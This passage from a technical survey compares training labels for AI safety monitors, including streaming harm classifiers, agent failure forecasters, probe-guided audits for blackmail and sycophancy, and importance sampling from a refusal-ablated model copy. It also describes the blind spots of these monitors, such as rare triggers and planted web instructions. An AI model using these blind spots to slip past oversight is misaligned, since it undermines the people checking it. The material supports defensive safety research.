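Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, used even finer labels in FineHarm, their dataset of 29,000 prompts with replies. A language model judges whether each sentence is harmful. In harmful sentences, the nouns, verbs and adjectives get the label "harmful", but words such as prepositions do not. Their monitor learns to predict both these labels and the label for the whole reply. An extra loss term penalizes it for calling a reply harmful when no token scores high. The monitor stops the reply after it detects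 a set number of harmful tokens.

The monitor matched classifiers that read the full reply, after seeing only 18% of the tokens on average. Li and colleagues measured the alarm's position from the start of the reply, not from the onset of the harm, so the 18% figure does not show whether the alarm came before the harm. Harmful words in their dataset are spread fairly evenly from beginning to end, so many alarms may have come after the first harmful word.

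Kavumba and colleagues compared forecasting with boundary detection on 813 unsafe replies. An alarm required two unsafe predictions in a row, and it counted as on time if it came before the end of the first sentence that annotators had marked as unsafe. For the 8B models, the results were:

| Monitor | On time | Late | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| StreamGuard | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream (strict) | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% |

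On harmless replies that resemble unsafe ones, StreamGuard had a false-alarm rate of 4.5%, against 4.6% for its rival, so it did not achieve this by raising more alarms in general. The results were less clear for the middle-sized models, where StreamGuard missed fewer unsafe replies (4.8% against 6.3%) but had a higher false-alarm rate (6.0% against 4.9%).

The comparison is good evidence that averaged rollouts can replace boundary labels. It is weaker evidence for early warning, because an alarm in the middle of the unsafe sentence still counted as on time. In 91% of the replies that sentence came first, so there was almost no harmless text before it in which to raise an alarm. The two monitors also differ in their base models and training data. The judge that scored StreamGuard's rollouts belongs to the same Qwen3Guard family as the monitor StreamGuard was compared with, so part of the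 gain may come from learning from a strong judge of complete replies.

A developer can turn a boundary label into a forecasting target by labeling the prefixes shortly before the boundary. *AERIC* (2026) describes a monitor whose training labels use the onset positions from FineHarm. A prefix is labeled 1 if harm begins soon after it, as in the last row of the first table. A probe trained on this label estimates the probability that harm is about to start, and two further probes adjust its score. One lowers the score when it detects signs of a safe or calming continuation, because an emotional conversation can be appropriate. The other raises the score when the reply is drifting away from safe replies to the same prompt. Adding these adjustments gives a score that ranks prefixes but is no longer a probability.

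On a test of subtly harmful dialogue, this monitor ranked a harmful reply above a harmless one 71% of the time, against 68% for a 4B version of Qwen3Guard-Stream. These figures use the score at the end of the reply, so they measure how well each monitor judges a complete reply, not how well it warns of harm in advance. In separate tests on harmful requests, with the threshold set to allow alarms on at most 10% of safe calibration examples, it raised an alarm within 64 tokens on 47% to 74% of prompts. Those tests didn't check whether the reply would have been harmful, so the count may include unnecessary alarms where the model was about to refuse.

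### Should a harmless opening get a score of 0.5?

Anthropic's next version keeps the final verdict as the label but changes which positions matter in training. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) train a linear probe on the activations of the model it guards, and use it as a low-compute first check before a larger classifier. They imagine two exchanges that share a harmless opening, only one of which turns harmful. Ordinary cross-entropy pushes the score towards 0.5 throughout the opening, which they consider wrong because the opening is harmless.

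Their solution is to weight the loss at each position by how suspicious the probe already finds it. Let z_t be the probe's raw score at token t, averaged over the latest 16 tokens. A raw score of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5, and negative scores lean towards harmless. The loss for one exchange is

L = Σ w_t · CE(y, σ(z_t)), with w_t = exp(z_t / s) / Σ_u exp(z_u / s),

where CE is the cross-entropy, σ turns a raw score into a probability, and s controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. If s is very large, all positions count equally. If it is close to 0, only the highest-scoring one counts. Cunningham and colleagues use s = 1.

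Suppose an exchange has three positions with raw scores of −4, −4 and 4, or probabilities of about 0.02, 0.02 and 0.98. If the exchange is harmful, the first two scores are badly wrong, and an equally weighted loss would be 2.68. The new weights give those two positions together less than a thousandth of the total, so the loss is only 0.02 and the probe is barely penalized for scoring the opening as harmless. If the exchange is harmless, the last score is a false alarm, and the new weights raise the loss from 1.35 to 4.02. This fits how such a monitor is used, since one alarm is enough to block a harmless reply.

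In tests on about 7,000 recorded attempts to get dangerous information out of the model, the probe with both the smoothing and the weights let the fewest attacks through. Leaving out either one made the probe worse, and leaving out both was worst. The full probe also let fewer attacks through than versions with the running maximum, including the gradual one from Sharma and colleagues. The thresholds were comparable because each classifier refused 0.1% of a set of ordinary conversations.

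A score of 0.5 is the correct forecast if half of the completions are harmful, but for a generic opening it usually reflects the training mix. Kavumba and colleagues similarly object that final verdicts label openings such as "I" or "The" unsafe whenever the reply turns out to be harmful. Sampling completions lowers those labels, because few replies that start with "The" are harmful. Both teams therefore want a low score at token 20.

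They differ at token 100, where nothing harmful has appeared but 80% of the completions will be harmful. StreamGuard's target there is 0.8. The weighted loss allows an early alarm but barely encourages one, because the loss on a harmful exchange is low as soon as any position gets a confident score, whether at token 100 or token 150. The experiment doesn't test for early alarms either, since Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as blocked if the probe flagged it at any point.

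How much this matters depends on the harm. A dangerous technical answer builds up over many tokens, so stopping it somewhat late may still withhold most of what the user wanted. An agent that submits a false accusation does all the damage in one step, so an alarm raised just afterward is useless. The forecast seems clearly better in that case. There is no direct comparison of the two methods, because Kavumba and colleagues did not test against Anthropic's classifiers, which are not public.

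### Forecasting failures in agent runs

Several developers have built agent monitors that explicitly predict the future. In *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026), experts first choose a few yes-or-no facts about the situation, such as whether the stove is on and whether a household robot is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is a state, and some states count as unsafe. The system then counts how often each state follows each of the others in recorded runs.

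These counts give a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. If p(s) is the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from state s, then p is 1 for unsafe states, and for the others

p(s) = Σ P(s → s′) · p(s′),

summing over the possible next states s′. Suppose a state leads to an unsafe one 10% of the time, to a permanently safe one 60% of the time, and back to itself otherwise. Then p = 0.1 + 0.3p, which gives p = 0.1/0.7, or about 0.14. The probability of staying safe is 0.86. With a threshold of 0.9, the monitor would step in, for example by adding a warning to the agent's prompt.

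This is again an expected-value target with a binary outcome, but the method doesn't need rollouts or a label for each prefix. Even runs that ended well are useful, because they show how often the robot leaves the kitchen with the stove on. But the monitor doesn't account for anything the experts left out. For household tasks, the system also adds one to the count of every transition that the experts consider possible, so an accident that never occurred in the recorded runs still gets a small probability, whose size comes from the added count rather than from evidence.

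In household simulations, warnings in the prompt reduced unsafe behavior by 65% and kept 80% of the completed tasks. Halting the agent reduced unsafe behavior by 94%, but the agent completed fewer tasks. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues also tested the method in a driving simulator. In one collision scenario, stepping in when the probability of staying safe fell below 0.3 gave a third of a second of warning, while a threshold of 0.7 gave almost 24 seconds.

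*PrefixGuard* predicts the probability that an agent will fail its task within a chosen number of further steps (the horizon), or at all if the horizon is infinite. The monitor is a small recurrent network that updates a running summary of the run after every step. Its training labels come from the final verdict on each run. On four benchmarks, with thresholds set for a false-alarm rate of about 10%, it caught between 56% and 93% of failed runs, averaged over horizons.

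Longer horizons brought earlier alarms but sometimes caught fewer failures. The developers attribute this to noisier labels, since a longer horizon marks more prefixes as risky when the failure is still far away. For rare catastrophes, both short and long horizons have drawbacks. A three-step horizon labels a prefix 0 even if disaster is certain four steps later, while with an infinite horizon the monitor has to detect faint signs in early steps.

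A benchmark's verdict can also miss rule violations. When the developers checked customer-service runs against five rules for using tools, they found violations in 21 of the 265 runs that the benchmark had counted as successes. A monitor trained on those verdicts learns to treat such runs as acceptable.

### Which of these labels can express severity?

Almost all of these monitors are trained on yes-or-no labels, so their scores estimate the likelihood of harm but not its severity. The table shows what each label would need to capture severity as well.

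| Monitor | Label in training | What severity would require |
|---|---|---|
| Kavumba and colleagues | Average of judge scores from 0 to 1 | A judge that grades damage |
| Sharma and colleagues | Harmful or harmless conversation | Graded verdicts |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Another classifier's score from 0 to 1 | A classifier that grades damage |
| Chan and colleagues | Safe or unsafe answer | Graded verdicts |
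| Wang and colleagues | Harmful or harmless reply, if three judges agree | Graded verdicts, including disputed cases |
| Li and colleagues | Harmful or harmless words and replies | Grades for words and replies |
| *AERIC* | Onset of harm close ahead or not | A grade for the harm that follows |
| Wang, Poskitt and colleagues | Safe or unsafe states | A severity for each unsafe state |
| *PrefixGuard* | Failure within the horizon or not | Graded failures |

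StreamGuard comes closest to forecasting average severity. Its label is already an average of numbers between 0 and 1, so it would become such a forecast if the judge graded damage on that scale and the complete reply also got a graded label. But the present judge is a safety classifier, so its scores may measure confidence instead of damage. The Constitutional Classifiers++ probe has the same problem. Its labels also lie between 0 and 1, but they come from a larger classifier trained to tell harmful exchanges from harmless ones, and plain 0-or-1 labels worked about equally well.

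Cross-entropy loss accepts any label between 0 and 1, so it does not prevent developers from training on graded scores. Some developers had graded scores but did not train on them. Chan and colleagues converted any continuous score from their judges to "safe" or "unsafe" at a cutoff of 0.5. Sharma and colleagues graded replies by how many pieces of harmful information they contained, but used these grades to measure the success of attacks and trained the classifier on yes-or-no labels.

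Severity would also be simple to add to the Markov chain. Every unsafe state currently has the value 1. If the experts instead gave a burnt pan the value 1 and a house fire 1,000, the same equation would return the expected harm. A 14% chance of a burnt pan would then score 0.14, and a 0.1% chance of a house fire would score 1.

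## What changes when the worst sampled outcome replaces the average?

StreamGuard's label for a prefix is the average of 16 scores, one for each rollout. A developer who worries about rare bad endings could use the highest of the 16 scores instead, with the same rollouts and judge. Kavumba and colleagues tried this, along with the median and the lowest score. Their experiment directly compares an average target with a worst-case target, but the result is hard to interpret because every version used the same threshold.

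### Four labels from the same rollouts

The team trained the 8B version of StreamGuard three times on each kind of label. The threshold was always 0.5. These are the averages over the three training runs:

| Label | On time | Late | Missed | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% | 81.9 |
| Median | 90.1% | 3.6% | 6.3% | 4.8% | 81.2 |
| Maximum | 95.1% | 1.2% | 3.8% | 6.8% | 79.0 |
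| Minimum | 82.5% | 9.0% | 8.6% | 4.1% | 80.9 |

The alarm figures come from the same test replies as the comparison with Qwen3Guard-Stream, and F1 is an average over six benchmarks.

The monitor trained on the maximum caught about 20 more of the 813 unsafe replies on time than the one trained on the mean and missed about 9 fewer, but its false-alarm rate was 50% higher. These differences are much larger than the variation between training runs, which had a standard deviation of 0.4 points or less. F1 fell from 77.8 to 71.2 on the WildGuardTest benchmark but rose slightly on SafeRLHF, from 69.2 to 69.8.

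### A lower threshold in disguise

Suppose the judge's scores are binary and a share p of a prefix's completions is harmful. Each rollout is harmless with probability 1 − p, so the maximum score over M rollouts is 0 with probability (1 − p)^M and 1 otherwise. A monitor trained on many similar prefixes learns to predict the average of these labels, which is 1 − (1 − p)^M. The minimum is 1 only if every rollout is harmful, so its average is p^M.

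With 16 rollouts, a monitor that learned each target perfectly would give these scores:

| Share of harmful completions | Mean | Maximum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.00 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.85 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the monitor trained on the mean raises an alarm when p is above 50%. The monitor trained on the maximum raises one when 1 − (1 − p)^16 > 0.5, which means p is above 1 − 0.5^(1/16), or about 4.2%. For the minimum, p has to exceed 95.8%. Switching from the mean to the maximum therefore lowers the p needed for an alarm by a factor of about twelve. Lowering the threshold of a perfect mean monitor to about 0.042 would produce the same alarms.

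The alarm point also depends on the number of rollouts. A monitor trained on the maximum raises an alarm at a risk of 16% with 4 rollouts and at 0.7% with 100. A developer who doubled the number of rollouts to get better labels would roughly halve the alarm point without meaning to.

Much of what Kavumba and colleagues found fits this explanation. Both on-time alarms and false alarms increase from the minimum to the mean to the maximum. The increase is smaller than a drop in the alarm point from 50% to 4% might suggest, probably because few test prefixes have risks between those values. Most unsafe replies turn harmful in their first sentence, so the risk is likely to be high almost from the start.

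The threshold does not explain everything, though. A perfect median monitor would also raise an alarm at 50%, but the median version was on time less often than the mean version and had no fewer false alarms. Training on the median may have produced a less accurate monitor because the median discards information that the mean keeps. For example, 9 harmful rollouts out of 16 give the same median as 16 out of 16.

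The maximum also amplifies the judge's mistakes. Suppose a prefix has only harmless completions, but the judge wrongly flags 5% of them. The average label is 0.05, which does little damage. The maximum is 1 for 56% of such prefixes, so the monitor learns to raise an alarm on them. Lowering the threshold of a monitor trained on the average to 0.042 would cause the same false alarms.

To test whether the maximum does more than lower the threshold, a researcher would set the thresholds so that both monitors raise false alarms on the same share of harmless replies, then compare how many unsafe replies each catches on time. If they catch equally many, the new label only had the effect of lowering the threshold. If the maximum version catches more, training on the new label improved how it ranks prefixes. Kavumba and colleagues report each version only at a threshold of 0.5, so their results can't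 show which is true.

Some of their other experiments produced mean-trained monitors with different false-alarm rates. One is the monitor with rollouts from Llama 3 8B alone. For another, the team labeled only the first token and every fourth one after it, and that monitor had 5.7% false alarms and 93.5% on-time alarms. Both were on time more often than the main version but had more false alarms. The maximum version, with 6.8% false alarms and 95.1% on-time alarms, roughly continues this trend. These few points are weak evidence, but they give no reason to think that the maximum ranks prefixes better.

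There is some reason to expect a monitor trained on the worst sampled outcome to rank prefixes less accurately when the risk is high. At a risk of 1%, 99% of prefixes have at most one harmful rollout among the 16, so the maximum loses almost no information compared with the average. As the risk grows, the expected maximum levels off near 1, so an operator who wanted alarms only above a 50% risk would have to set the threshold at 0.99998.

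### What the maximum does with graded harm

If harm comes in degrees, the maximum can distinguish prefixes with the same mean, which no threshold on the mean can do. Prefix A, which always ends in a harm of 1, and prefix B, which ends in a harm of 100 in 1% of completions, both have a mean of 1. Sixteen rollouts from B include the harm of 100 about 15% of the time, so the expected maximum is 14.9 for B and 1 for A.

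The maximum of M rollouts roughly approximates CVaR with α set to 1/M. For B, CVaR(1/16) is 16, close to the expected maximum of 14.9. The two are also nearly equal for binary risks when p is far below 1/M, because the expected maximum, 1 − (1 − p)^M, is then about Mp, which is the CVaR.

The StreamGuard experiment could not show this advantage because its judge does not grade damage. The experiment also does not test very rare outcomes, which 16 rollouts would usually miss.

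### Searching for bad behavior

Developers also use forecasts of harm to look for bad behavior before releasing a model. In an automated audit, one model plays the user and tries to get another model to misbehave. The auditor can try many lines of conversation and has to choose which ones to continue. In *Value Probes*, Jao and Lampinen (2026) trained linear probes on the audited model's activations to predict which lines were worth continuing, and compared an average target with a maximum target.

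An audit forms a tree. After each exchange, the auditor proposes several possible next messages, and each message with its reply becomes a new branch. A judge scores every exchange from 0 to 1 for the behavior in question. The team then worked backwards from the ends of the recorded conversations to give each exchange s a value:

- Expected value: V(s) = r(s) + 0.9 × the average of V over the next exchanges
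- Maximum value: V(s) = r(s) + 0.9 × the highest V among the next exchanges

Here r(s) is the judge's score for the exchange itself, and the factor 0.9 reduces the weight of later exchanges. Suppose an exchange scores 0 and has two possible follow-ups, which end the conversation with scores of 0.1 and 0.9. Its expected value is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and its maximum value is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

The probes guided a search that kept four branches alive. At each turn, the auditor proposed two messages per branch, and the search kept the four highest-scoring of the eight results. The team audited three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 model for 18 behaviors, including blackmail and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), with ten audits for each behavior and size. The measure of success was the highest judge score reached anywhere in an audit:

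| How the search chose branches | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Expected-value probe | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Maximum-value probe | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 as a judge | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

This search has no threshold. It always keeps the four best branches, so a target that raises all the scores without changing their order has no effect. Any difference between the probes therefore comes from how they rank branches, which the StreamGuard experiment could not isolate. When Jao and Lampinen compared the two probes behavior by behavior, the maximum probe was better only on the smallest model, by 0.04 ± 0.03. On the larger models the differences were 0.01 and −0.01, both within the margin of error.

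Jao and Lampinen suggest three reasons for this. First, each branch had only two follow-ups, so its average and its maximum were never far apart. Second, a linear probe may be too simple to represent the gap between the best continuation and the average one, even if the model's activations contain that information. Third, both values are sums of noisy judge scores from several turns, and the noise may hide the difference.

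The first reason makes the experiment a weak test of tail-risk targets. The maximum of two non-negative numbers is at most twice their average, while the maximum of 16 such numbers can be 16 times their average. Jao and Lampinen note that a search with more follow-ups per branch would separate the two targets better.

The experiment also measures success in finding bad behavior rather than in raising alarms. It reports no false-alarm rate on ordinary conversations and does not measure how early a probe detects trouble. The maximum is also more natural in a search, because the auditor chooses which message to send next and a branch is therefore as useful as its best follow-up. When a monitor watches an agent fill in a form, the completion is sampled at random, and nobody is trying to make it the worst one. An attacker who can rewrite a request until the model complies is closer to the auditor,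 so a maximum over the user's possible messages makes more sense in that case.

These probes also don't rank one severe act above many mild ones. The values add up scores over turns, so twelve exchanges in a row that each score 0.2 give the first one a value of about 1.4, while a single exchange with the top score of 1 and nothing afterwards gets only 1.

A further result is more useful for monitoring, because a well-behaved model rarely produces the bad behavior that a probe needs as training data. Jao and Lampinen ran transcripts from the 4B model's audits through larger models, then trained probes on the larger models' activations and the original judge scores. On the 12B and 27B models, these probes worked as well as probes trained on the models' own conversations. On the newer Gemma 4 31B, both kinds of probe reached 0.79, compared with 0.68 for random choice.

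A probe trained on data borrowed from the weaker model can therefore learn which conversations are heading towards misbehavior, but not how likely that misbehavior is, because the labels reflect how often the weaker model misbehaves.

### The worst moment in a reply

In other work, "worst case" refers to the worst moment in a single run. This meaning comes from reachability analysis, a control theory method that identifies the states from which a system will eventually fail. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a robot's unsafe states as those from which it is "doomed" to fail.

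Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, apply the method to language models. They start with a classifier that estimates the probability that a text is offensive, and define a safety margin ℓ as 0.5 minus this probability. A margin of 0 or less counts as failure, so lower numbers are worse, the opposite of the outcome score H. The value of a prefix ending at token t is the lowest margin from there to the end of the reply, at token T:

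V(t) = min ℓ(τ), for τ from t to T

Suppose the classifier's estimates for a growing reply are 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.3, perhaps because the reply contains an insult and then an apology. The margins are 0.4, 0.3, −0.3 and 0.2. The value is −0.3 at the first three points, so a perfect monitor would raise an alarm at the first point, before the insult.

A small neural network learns to predict these values from the model's activations. During training, each prefix gets a target based on its own margin and the value at the next token:

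V(t) = (1 − γ) ℓ(t) + γ min(ℓ(t), V(t + 1))

With γ at 0.99, this value is close to the lowest margin still to come, so a low margin late in the reply also lowers the values at earlier tokens. For comparison, Karnik and Bansal also trained a version that predicts only the margin of the finished reply. In the example, its target would be 0.2 at every point, so it would raise no alarm.

The monitor trained on the worst moment caught 98.5% of Llama 2 7B's offensive replies, compared with 96.0% for the one trained on the final margin, but it let through fewer of the safe replies (75.0% compared with 84.0%). It also raised its first alarm on offensive replies earlier for all five language models in the study, on average between tokens 7 and 12 instead of between tokens 10 and 29.

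These results resemble StreamGuard's, with more and earlier alarms but also more false ones, perhaps for a similar reason. The lowest margin in a reply can't be higher than the final margin, so the worst-moment target can only move the score towards an alarm. Karnik and Bansal did not compare the two versions at the same false-alarm rate either. Their test also puts the worst-moment version at a disadvantage, because they judged each reply only by its finished text, so an alarm on the reply with the insult and the apology would count as false.

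Karnik and Bansal's method considers only one completion of each prefix, because it assumes greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely token. Deployed models usually sample their tokens, and the greedy reply can be a poor guide to the other possible replies. In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) found that four models whose greedy replies to harmful requests were always safe still gave harmful continuations a probability of about 0.4% to 21%. For a model that samples, a developer would have to find the worst moment of each completion, then choose between the average and the tail across completions.

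Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, use reachability to guard agents in simulated driving and online shopping. Their value measures how close the agent would come to failure if it did everything it could from now on to avoid it. This suits a guardrail that can steer the agent to safety, because it can wait to take over until recovery is about to become impossible. In their shopping example, the margin is the user's bank balance minus their monthly cost of living, so it could show how severe a failure is, but the guardrail acts only on whether the value is above zero.

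Despite its worst-case form, this value can be positive even when a rare catastrophe is possible, because it averages over the random ways the world may respond. Suppose a purchase leads to a state worth $10 in 99% of cases and −$500 in the remaining 1%. The average is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 500, or $4.90, which is positive, so the guardrail would allow the purchase. Pandya and colleagues also mention a stricter version for cases in which the agent is unsure of the true state of the world, which requires every state the agent considers possible to be safe.

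### Why the true worst case says nothing

The sampled maximum covers 16 completions, and Karnik and Bansal's value covers one. A true worst-case target, the highest outcome score over every completion the model could produce, would be almost useless for a chat monitor.

A language model gives each token in its vocabulary a raw score x and converts it to a probability with the formula exp(x_i) / Σ exp(x_j). Exponentials are never zero, so every token has a nonzero probability. The probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is also above zero. After the words "The weather today is", the model could write instructions for a bomb, perhaps with a probability of 10^−300. The true worst case is therefore 1 both for this prefix and for "To build a bomb, first you must". A monitor trained to predict the true worst case would give every prefix the same score.

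Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023), in *Taming AI Bots*, reach a similar conclusion in a more abstract setting, showing that a well-trained chatbot can reach any meaning, though with small probability. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, try to bound the probability of harm because it is rarely exactly zero. They also show how much a sampled worst case depends on the model's settings. For one prompt, they found no harmful replies at a temperature (a setting for randomness) of 0.7, but four at 1.0. The maximum over the samples would therefore rise from 0 to 1.

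Some systems discard the least likely tokens before sampling, which makes certain texts impossible. The worst case then depends on where the cutoff lies, since a small shift in the cutoff can determine whether a harmful continuation counts in full or not at all.

A useful worst-case target needs some way to leave out extremely improbable outcomes. CVaR does this with α, a quantile with τ, and the sampled maximum with the number of rollouts, M. If one completion in 10,000 is harmful, the expected maximum is 0.0016 with 16 rollouts, 0.63 with 10,000 and almost 1 with 100,000. For a maximum target, M therefore determines which risks the monitor reports as well as how much compute is needed.

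The true worst case is more informative about an agent's permissions. If an agent cannot submit forms, none of its completions can send a false tip to the police. The developers can check this without training a monitor to predict it.

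## Can training data show a monitor the rare catastrophes?

No training target can reflect a catastrophe that never appears among the rollouts. With 16 rollouts per prefix, as in StreamGuard's labels, an outcome with a probability of 1% is missing about 85% of the time. Rarer outcomes need far more rollouts:

| Probability of the outcome | Chance that 16 rollouts miss it | Rollouts for a 95% chance of seeing it |
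|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 29 |
| 1% | 85% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 98.4% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 99.8% | 29,956 |

Language models produce some harmful replies so rarely that a small sample would probably miss them. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 313 harmful requests. With greedy decoding, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 sampled replies per request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of them. Judge errors may explain part of the increase. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000 on average, a request with 10,000 harmless replies has a 63% chance of getting at least one false flag.

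### When similar prefixes fill the gap

A monitor can still learn the right average from labels that are mostly wrong. Suppose 1,000 similar prefixes each have a 1% chance of catastrophe, and a developer draws 16 rollouts from each. About 851 prefixes get a label of 0, which is too low, and the other 149 get at least 1/16, which is too high. But the 16,000 rollouts contain about 160 catastrophes, give or take 13, so the labels average about 1%, the true chance. A monitor that cannot tell these prefixes apart learns that average.

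Pooling labels across prefixes doesn't correct CVaR in the same way. Suppose every prefix is like prefix B, with a 1% chance of harm 100 and a CVaR(0.05) of 20. Five percent of 16 rollouts is less than one rollout, so each label is the highest harm score among the 16, which averages 14.9 instead of 20. Adding more prefixes doesn't remove this bias, so the developer would have to pool the raw scores before calculating CVaR.

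Pooling fails when the catastrophe depends on a rare trigger. Suppose one web page in 10,000 contains hidden instructions that make an agent send a false accusation half the time. A training set with 5,000 random pages has a 61% chance of containing no such page, and more rollouts from the other pages won't reveal the problem. StreamGuard's rollouts similarly can't show a catastrophe that begins with a harmless request, because Kavumba and colleagues sampled rollouts only for unsafe prompts. They did this because all the unsafe replies in their datasets came from such prompts.

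It also fails for a prefix unlike any other in the training set, because the monitor has only that prefix's own 16 rollouts to learn from. Prefixes that look alike may also differ in risk, and a monitor that treats them as the same could then be badly wrong about at least one of them. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite each harmful request 25 times without changing its meaning. They estimated that Llama 3.1 8B would reply harmfully to a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes roughly once in 8 million samples, but to one of its rewrites in 28% of samples.

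More ordinary data helps little with rare catastrophes, and transcripts from a weaker model don't show how often the monitored model misbehaves. Like the training set, the calibration set lacks harmful runs, and nobody can measure a miss rate without them.

### Rollouts from a less safe copy

Importance sampling supplies both examples of misbehavior and their frequency. The developer samples completions from a less safe copy of the model, in which harm is common, and then gives each harmful completion less weight to correct for this. Let p(x) be the probability that the monitored model produces completion x, and q(x) the probability that the copy does. With k completions x₁, …, x_k from the copy, the estimated probability of harm is

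(1/k) Σ [p(x_i) / q(x_i)] · h(x_i),

where h(x_i) is 1 if the completion is harmful and 0 if not. On average this gives the right answer, because the copy produces x with probability q(x), and q(x) · p(x)/q(x) = p(x). The copy must be able to produce every harmful completion that the monitored model can.

Suppose the half-filled police form leads to a false accusation in 1% of the monitored model's completions and 50% of the copy's, and that the accusation always has the same wording. Each accusation then gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. If 8 of 16 completions from the copy are accusations, the estimated probability of an accusation from the monitored model is 8 × 0.02 / 16 = 0.01. The chance of seeing no accusations in the 16 completions is 1 in 65,536. The estimate has a standard deviation of 0.0025, so these 16 completions are as informative as about 1,600 ordinary rollouts.

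Real savings are smaller, because the ratio p/q varies between completions. Suppose the accusation can name either a stranger or a police officer:

| Accused | Monitored model | Copy | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger | 0.1% | 49.9% | 0.002 |
| Police officer | 0.9% | 0.1% | 9 |

In 98% of cases, a sample of sixteen completions from the copy includes no accusation against an officer. The estimate is then about 0.001, a tenth of the true risk, even though half the completions are accusations. In the other 2%, a single accusation against an officer adds 9/16 to the estimate, making it far too high.

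The copy should therefore misbehave often, but in the same ways as the original. Angell and colleagues make such a copy by activation steering, which changes a model's internal activations while it runs. They compare the average activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts to find a direction associated with refusing, then partly remove it. Stronger steering produces more harmful replies but makes the weights p/q more uneven. To limit this, they can mix the copy's token probabilities with the original's, or switch back to the original model after the first few tokens, after which p/q stops changing. They use a tenth of the requests to choose the settings that give the least variable estimates.

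With these copies, the team matched estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. The method also worked for sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts). For these behaviors, it was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and the gains were largest for the rarest behavior.

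The evidence is weaker at the bottom of the range. At a probability of 1 in 10,000, the 10,000 reference samples contain only one harmful reply on average, and the team excluded any request whose reference samples contained no harmful replies. Some published estimates are as low as 5 × 10^−12, which ordinary sampling can't confirm. A very low estimate may mean that the model is safe, or that the copy rarely misbehaves in the way the original would.

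Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to evaluate models on complete requests, but extending it to label prefixes for a monitor looks straightforward. The developer would keep the prefix fixed, let the copy write the rest, and calculate the ratio over the new tokens only. The weights would also work for graded harm. In the example with one wording, eight accusations with a weight of 0.02 each represent 1% of completions, so if each does harm of 100, CVaR(0.05) is correctly estimated at 20. Using 500 samples per prefix would take 31 times as many rollouts as StreamGuard's labels did. But the estimates are right on average, so a developer could draw fewer samples per prefix and rely on pooling.

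The method would be harder to apply to long agent runs. A website's responses have the same probability whichever model is acting, so they cancel out of the ratio, but the weight is still the product of the ratios for all the agent's tokens. If the copy's probability for each token is off by 1% in the same direction, the weight is off by a factor of about 21,000 after 1,000 tokens. Angell and colleagues describe how to extend the method to conversations with a simulated user but tested only single replies. The method also requires access to the model's parameters, which an outside monitor developer may not have.

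### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

Another approach is to estimate how bad the worst cases will get without sampling any of them. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) measures the probability that each test prompt leads to a given harmful output, then extrapolates from the riskiest test prompts to the riskiest prompt in a much larger deployment.

Suppose that among 1,000 test prompts, one in 100 has a p of at least 10^−6 and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 10^−4. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third with every tenfold increase in prompts, it reaches 2.67 for the riskiest prompt in 10,000 and 1.78 for the riskiest in 100,000. Those are probabilities of about 0.2% and 1.7%, compared with 0.01% for the riskiest test prompt.

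To turn this pattern into a straight line, Jones and colleagues give each prompt a score ψ = −log(−log p). They assume that for the highest scores,

log(share of prompts that score above ψ) = aψ + b.

The method fits a line with parameters a and b to the ten highest test scores, then extends it. Extreme value theory predicts a line like this for many distributions, though not all.

The team tested the method on Claude models, with prompts asking about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast how risky the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts would be. The forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a log-normal curve to all the scores. Since 72% of the forecasts were within one order of magnitude, some of the others must have been very far off. The forecasts were too low in 34% of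 cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because a single pass through the model is enough to calculate it. In a smaller test, the team sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, which suggests the method isn't limited to fixed sentences, though a keyword is a crude sign of harm.

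The line can only be right if the riskiest test prompts resemble the riskiest prompts in deployment, so the rare-trigger problem arises here too. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that when a rare kind of prompt is missing from the test set, the line describes only ordinary prompts and the forecast can be far too low.

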